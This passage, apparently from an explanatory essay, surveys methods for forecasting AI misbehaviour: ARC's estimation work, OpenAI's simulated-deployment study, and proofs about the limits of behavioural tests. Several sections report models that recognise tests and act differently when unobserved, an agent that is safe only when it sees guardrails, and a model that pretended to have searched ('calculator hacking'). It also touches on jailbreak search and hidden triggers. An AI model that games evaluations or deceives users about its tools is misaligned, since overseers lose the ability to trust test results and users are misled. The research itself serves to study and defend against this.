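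Wu and colleagues prove that for networks of a fixed depth, sampling takes n times as long as their best algorithm to reach the same error, where n is the number of units in each layer. The theorem assumes that the network is wide, the required error is small, and the activation function is a polynomial instead of a ReLU. In experiments on ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the algorithm sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the arithmetic that sampling did. It did even better on rare events. With about as much arithmetic as N samples would take, it sometimes estimated an event's probability to within 30% when that probability was only 1/(100N), so low that N samples would almost certainly miss the event.

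Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes algorithms that often take longer than sampling on a real computer, because the team hasn't optimised them for the hardware. A more important limit is that they rely on the weights being random. Training can create specific patterns among many units that the algorithm would leave out, and the Center suspects that it would need advice about which patterns to track. The Center's *Competing with sampling* reports progress on trained two-layer networks, and its *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* extends the methods to other random problems, including one about logic puzzles. The Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes the goal of estimating how often a model will cause a catastrophe. That would require methods for large trained models and an exact description of the inputs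 and of what counts as a catastrophe. Nobody yet has such a description for a general-purpose agent.

### The no-coincidence conjecture

An estimate that presumes independence goes wrong when the network has structure that the estimator doesn't know about. So it matters whether surprising behaviour always has an identifiable explanation. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has suggested that in mathematics, an apparently outrageous coincidence always has a reason. If 11% of the digits of π were 3s, we would expect to find out why, even if nobody could prove it.

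Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this into an exact conjecture about reversible circuits, in which different inputs always give different outputs. Each circuit has 3n input bits and 3n output bits, and the coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit scrambled its inputs at random, each of these would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that ends in ten zeros, so we would expect about 1,024 such cases. The chance of having none is around 10^−445.

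Some circuits have this property, such as the one that changes every 0 to 1 and every 1 to 0. According to the conjecture, there is a fast checker that takes a circuit and a short piece of advice, accepts every circuit with the property when given the right advice for that circuit, and rejects 99% of random circuits whatever the advice.

The advice serves as a certificate, but a weaker one, because the checker must sometimes accept circuits that lack the property. Consider a circuit that leaves the first n bits alone and scrambles the rest. There are only 2^n different cases to check, each with a chance of about 1 in 2^n, so the circuit has the property with a probability of about 37%. Whether it does is a matter of chance, and the only thing to explain is why the probability is so high. The same explanation applies to circuits of this kind that lack the property, so a checker that accepts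 it will accept them too.

If we changed 99% to 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. This would imply, for example, that every logic puzzle without a solution has a short proof that it has none, which most researchers doubt. The 99% version seems to be open. The Center thinks that if the conjecture is true, the usual axioms of mathematics probably can't prove it, since they couldn't rule out that some circuit has the property by pure chance. If the conjecture is false, the Center says it may stop believing that neural networks have the kind of explanations it is looking for.

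A proof of the conjecture would show that the advice exists, but not that anyone can find it quickly. It also wouldn't limit how often the checker would be wrong about designed or trained circuits, because the 99% is a share of random circuits.

### Forecasts that a developer checked

The best way to test a forecast of a model's behaviour is to make it before release and check it afterwards, but only one detailed published case of an AI developer doing this seems to exist so far. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) describes how OpenAI forecast the misbehaviour of its GPT-5 series. OpenAI took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model then graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual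 content or deceiving the user about tools. The share of bad replies was the forecast. After release, OpenAI graded real conversations with the new model in the same way to measure the actual rate.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The researchers fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the real rates, but these forecasts included a software change they had made after the release. For the other models, they worked entirely in hindsight.

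When the rate of some misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time. For the kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI's existing tests also cover, the simulation was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for those tests. The forecast rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones.

The researchers had also registered the hypothesis that the simulation would beat a simple forecast that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The results for GPT-5.4 didn't support this. The simulation was better for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but no better on average. Many rates had hardly changed, and for those the simple forecast is hard to beat. Where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was better in 8 of 11 cases.

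The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of this error came from differences between the simulation and the real system, not from changes in what users asked. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues say they have since fixed the likely main cause, but the effect can be measured only after another release.

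They had also predicted that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would appear in ChatGPT at a rate of about 0.003% or more, and they found none. That threshold, 3 in 100,000, is the upper bound the rule of three gives for 100,000 conversations with no failures. Williams and colleagues point out that a much rarer failure, such as a catastrophe that happens once in 10 million conversations, would probably not appear in a simulation of a million.

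People outside OpenAI can't see its users' conversations, but Sheahan and Carroll (2026) argue in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that governments and independent researchers also need realistic tests. When OpenAI's researchers instead used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Tests based on WildChat correctly predicted which of two models would do better 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

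### When the worst case comes back

All these methods assume that the system will meet conditions like those in the test. Conditions change even when nobody is trying to cause trouble. In OpenAI's data, misbehaviour rates typically varied more within one model's deployment than they changed from one model to the next, though updates to the model's instructions explain some of the variation within a deployment. A new tool can change conditions much more. For example, if an agent has never had access to a payment system, its record can't be used to estimate how often it would misuse one.

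A forecast also becomes less reliable when a developer uses it to choose or adjust models, as with the 100 versions above. OpenAI says it has already used the simulations to inform deployment decisions.

Someone who searches for failures undoes the guarantee more directly. Suppose one prompt in a million gets round a model's safeguards. Ordinary users will rarely write one, and 10,000 tests will probably find none. An attacker who tries prompts at random needs about a million attempts, and far fewer if the answers show which attempts came close. The attacker can then reuse and publish the successful prompt, which may work nearly every time for anyone who copies it. The question becomes whether any bad input exists, which brings back the hard search problems of the earlier sections. A model can also contain a hidden trigger, an input so specific that no feasible amount of testing would find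 it.

### Systems that recognise tests

The assumption also fails if the system can tell a test from real use and behaves differently in each. Williams and colleagues measured how easily this could happen with GPT-5.2. They gave a separate copy of the model complete records of conversations and tasks and asked whether each was a test. They also searched the model's written reasoning for remarks about being in an alignment test, and for *metagaming*, which is reasoning about how people are overseeing or grading it.

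| Measure | Real conversations | Ordinary tests |
|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test | 5.38% | 98.9–100% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.84–76.0% |
| Says it is in an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.20–26.80% (alignment tests only) |

The copy mostly relied on obvious features, such as exam-style questions or a request to create a file with a particular name. In the simulated deployment, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of the rates in real conversations, because the simulated conversations were real up to the last reply.

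These figures are for one model from one developer, and a model can recognise a test without behaving differently in it. But in the alignment tests, the graders more often judged that this kind of reasoning had affected the model's decisions. The last two measures depend on the model writing its reasoning down, so they could miss cases where it notices a test without mentioning it.

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proves a limit on what behavioural tests can show about an AI system. The theorem assumes that the tester sees the system's behaviour in only finitely many situations, that the system may respond to clues about whether it is being tested, and that there are two possible systems that behave identically in every situation the tester sees but differently elsewhere. Under these assumptions, no test of behaviour in those situations can show which of the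 two systems is being tested. For example, the tester may be unable to distinguish a system that always follows a norm from one that follows it only when someone is checking.

The last assumption already includes nearly all of the conclusion, so the theorem is less surprising than it may sound. The theorem doesn't cover methods that read the weights, and neither does the part of Agarwal's trilemma about procedures that only try inputs. Santos-Grueiro calls it a conditional limit and says behavioural tests are still informative.

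Two agents that fail about equally often in tests can fail at very different rates when conditions change. In one simulated example, the agents have to cross lava, and in the tests blue guardrails always surround the bridge. One agent always takes the safe path. The other takes it only when it sees enough guardrails, and otherwise takes a risky shortcut. In 100,000 test runs each, the agents failed 0.009% and 0.008% of the time. When the guardrails were there only half the time, the agent that always takes the safe path failed 0.024% of the time and the other failed 48.4%.

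Santos-Grueiro also proves a limit on how much a system's behaviour can differ between tests and real use. In a simple version, an observer sees the system's input, which comes from a test half of the time and from real use the other half, and guesses which it is. If the best possible observer is right 55% of the time, the system can't misbehave more than 10 percentage points more often in real use than in tests. Otherwise, an observer could run a copy of the system on the input, guess "real use" if the copy misbehaved and "test" otherwise, and be right more than 55% of the time.

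The limit is useful only when tests are extremely realistic. If a detector classifies 98.9% of tests and 5.38% of real conversations as tests, the limit allows a difference of more than 90 percentage points. For the limit to guarantee a difference below 1 in 10,000, even the best observer would have to be right no more than 50.005% of the time when distinguishing tests from real conversations.

OpenAI has tried to get closer to this for agents that write code. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to forecast, so another model imitated the tools, using a copy of the code and records of past tool calls. A detector then compared a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and tried to pick the real one. It chose wrongly 49.5% of the time, where perfect imitation would give 50%. If no detector could do better, the rate of any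 behaviour could differ by only about one percentage point between simulated and real sessions. But the researchers had tuned the simulation against this type of detector, and another type might find differences that this one missed.

### The program that does the opposite

A system that behaves well only in tests is a little like the program that runs its own predictor and then does the opposite of what it predicts. In both cases the behaviour depends on the test, so a good result is poor evidence of what happens outside it. Both also exploit a tester's use of a fixed method.

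But the self-referential program has to run its predictor, so a predictor with enough computing time can still predict it correctly. A trained system can be mispredicted without knowing about its predictor or targeting it. The agent in the lava example only looks for guardrails, so extra computing power doesn't help the testers if they spend it on more tests with guardrails.

In other respects, a trained network is easier to test than the self-referential program, because it isn't certain to make the test fail. If it behaves differently in tests, and testers remove the clue it relies on, it doesn't automatically start relying on another.

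Santos-Grueiro trained a small language model to answer with one label when its instructions mentioned an evaluation and with another when they mentioned deployment. The model chose the intended label every time when the instructions used the exact wording from training, but in only 459 of 2,880 cases when he reworded them. In two thirds of the reworded cases, it gave no valid label. The experiment shows that a model can behave differently when its instructions mention an evaluation, and that this behaviour can be fragile. Because he trained the model to do this, the result isn't evidence about how often ordinary training produces such behaviour.

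An AI model becomes more like the programs in undecidability proofs, which are constructed to defeat a predictor, when its developers train it in response to test results. If they change the model each time it fails, training may remove the misbehaviour, or it may teach the model to recognise the tests, even if nobody intends that. The tests alone can't show which has happened. But training only pushes the model to pass the tests the developers use, not to defeat every possible predictor, so a test that played no part in training can still reveal the misbehaviour.
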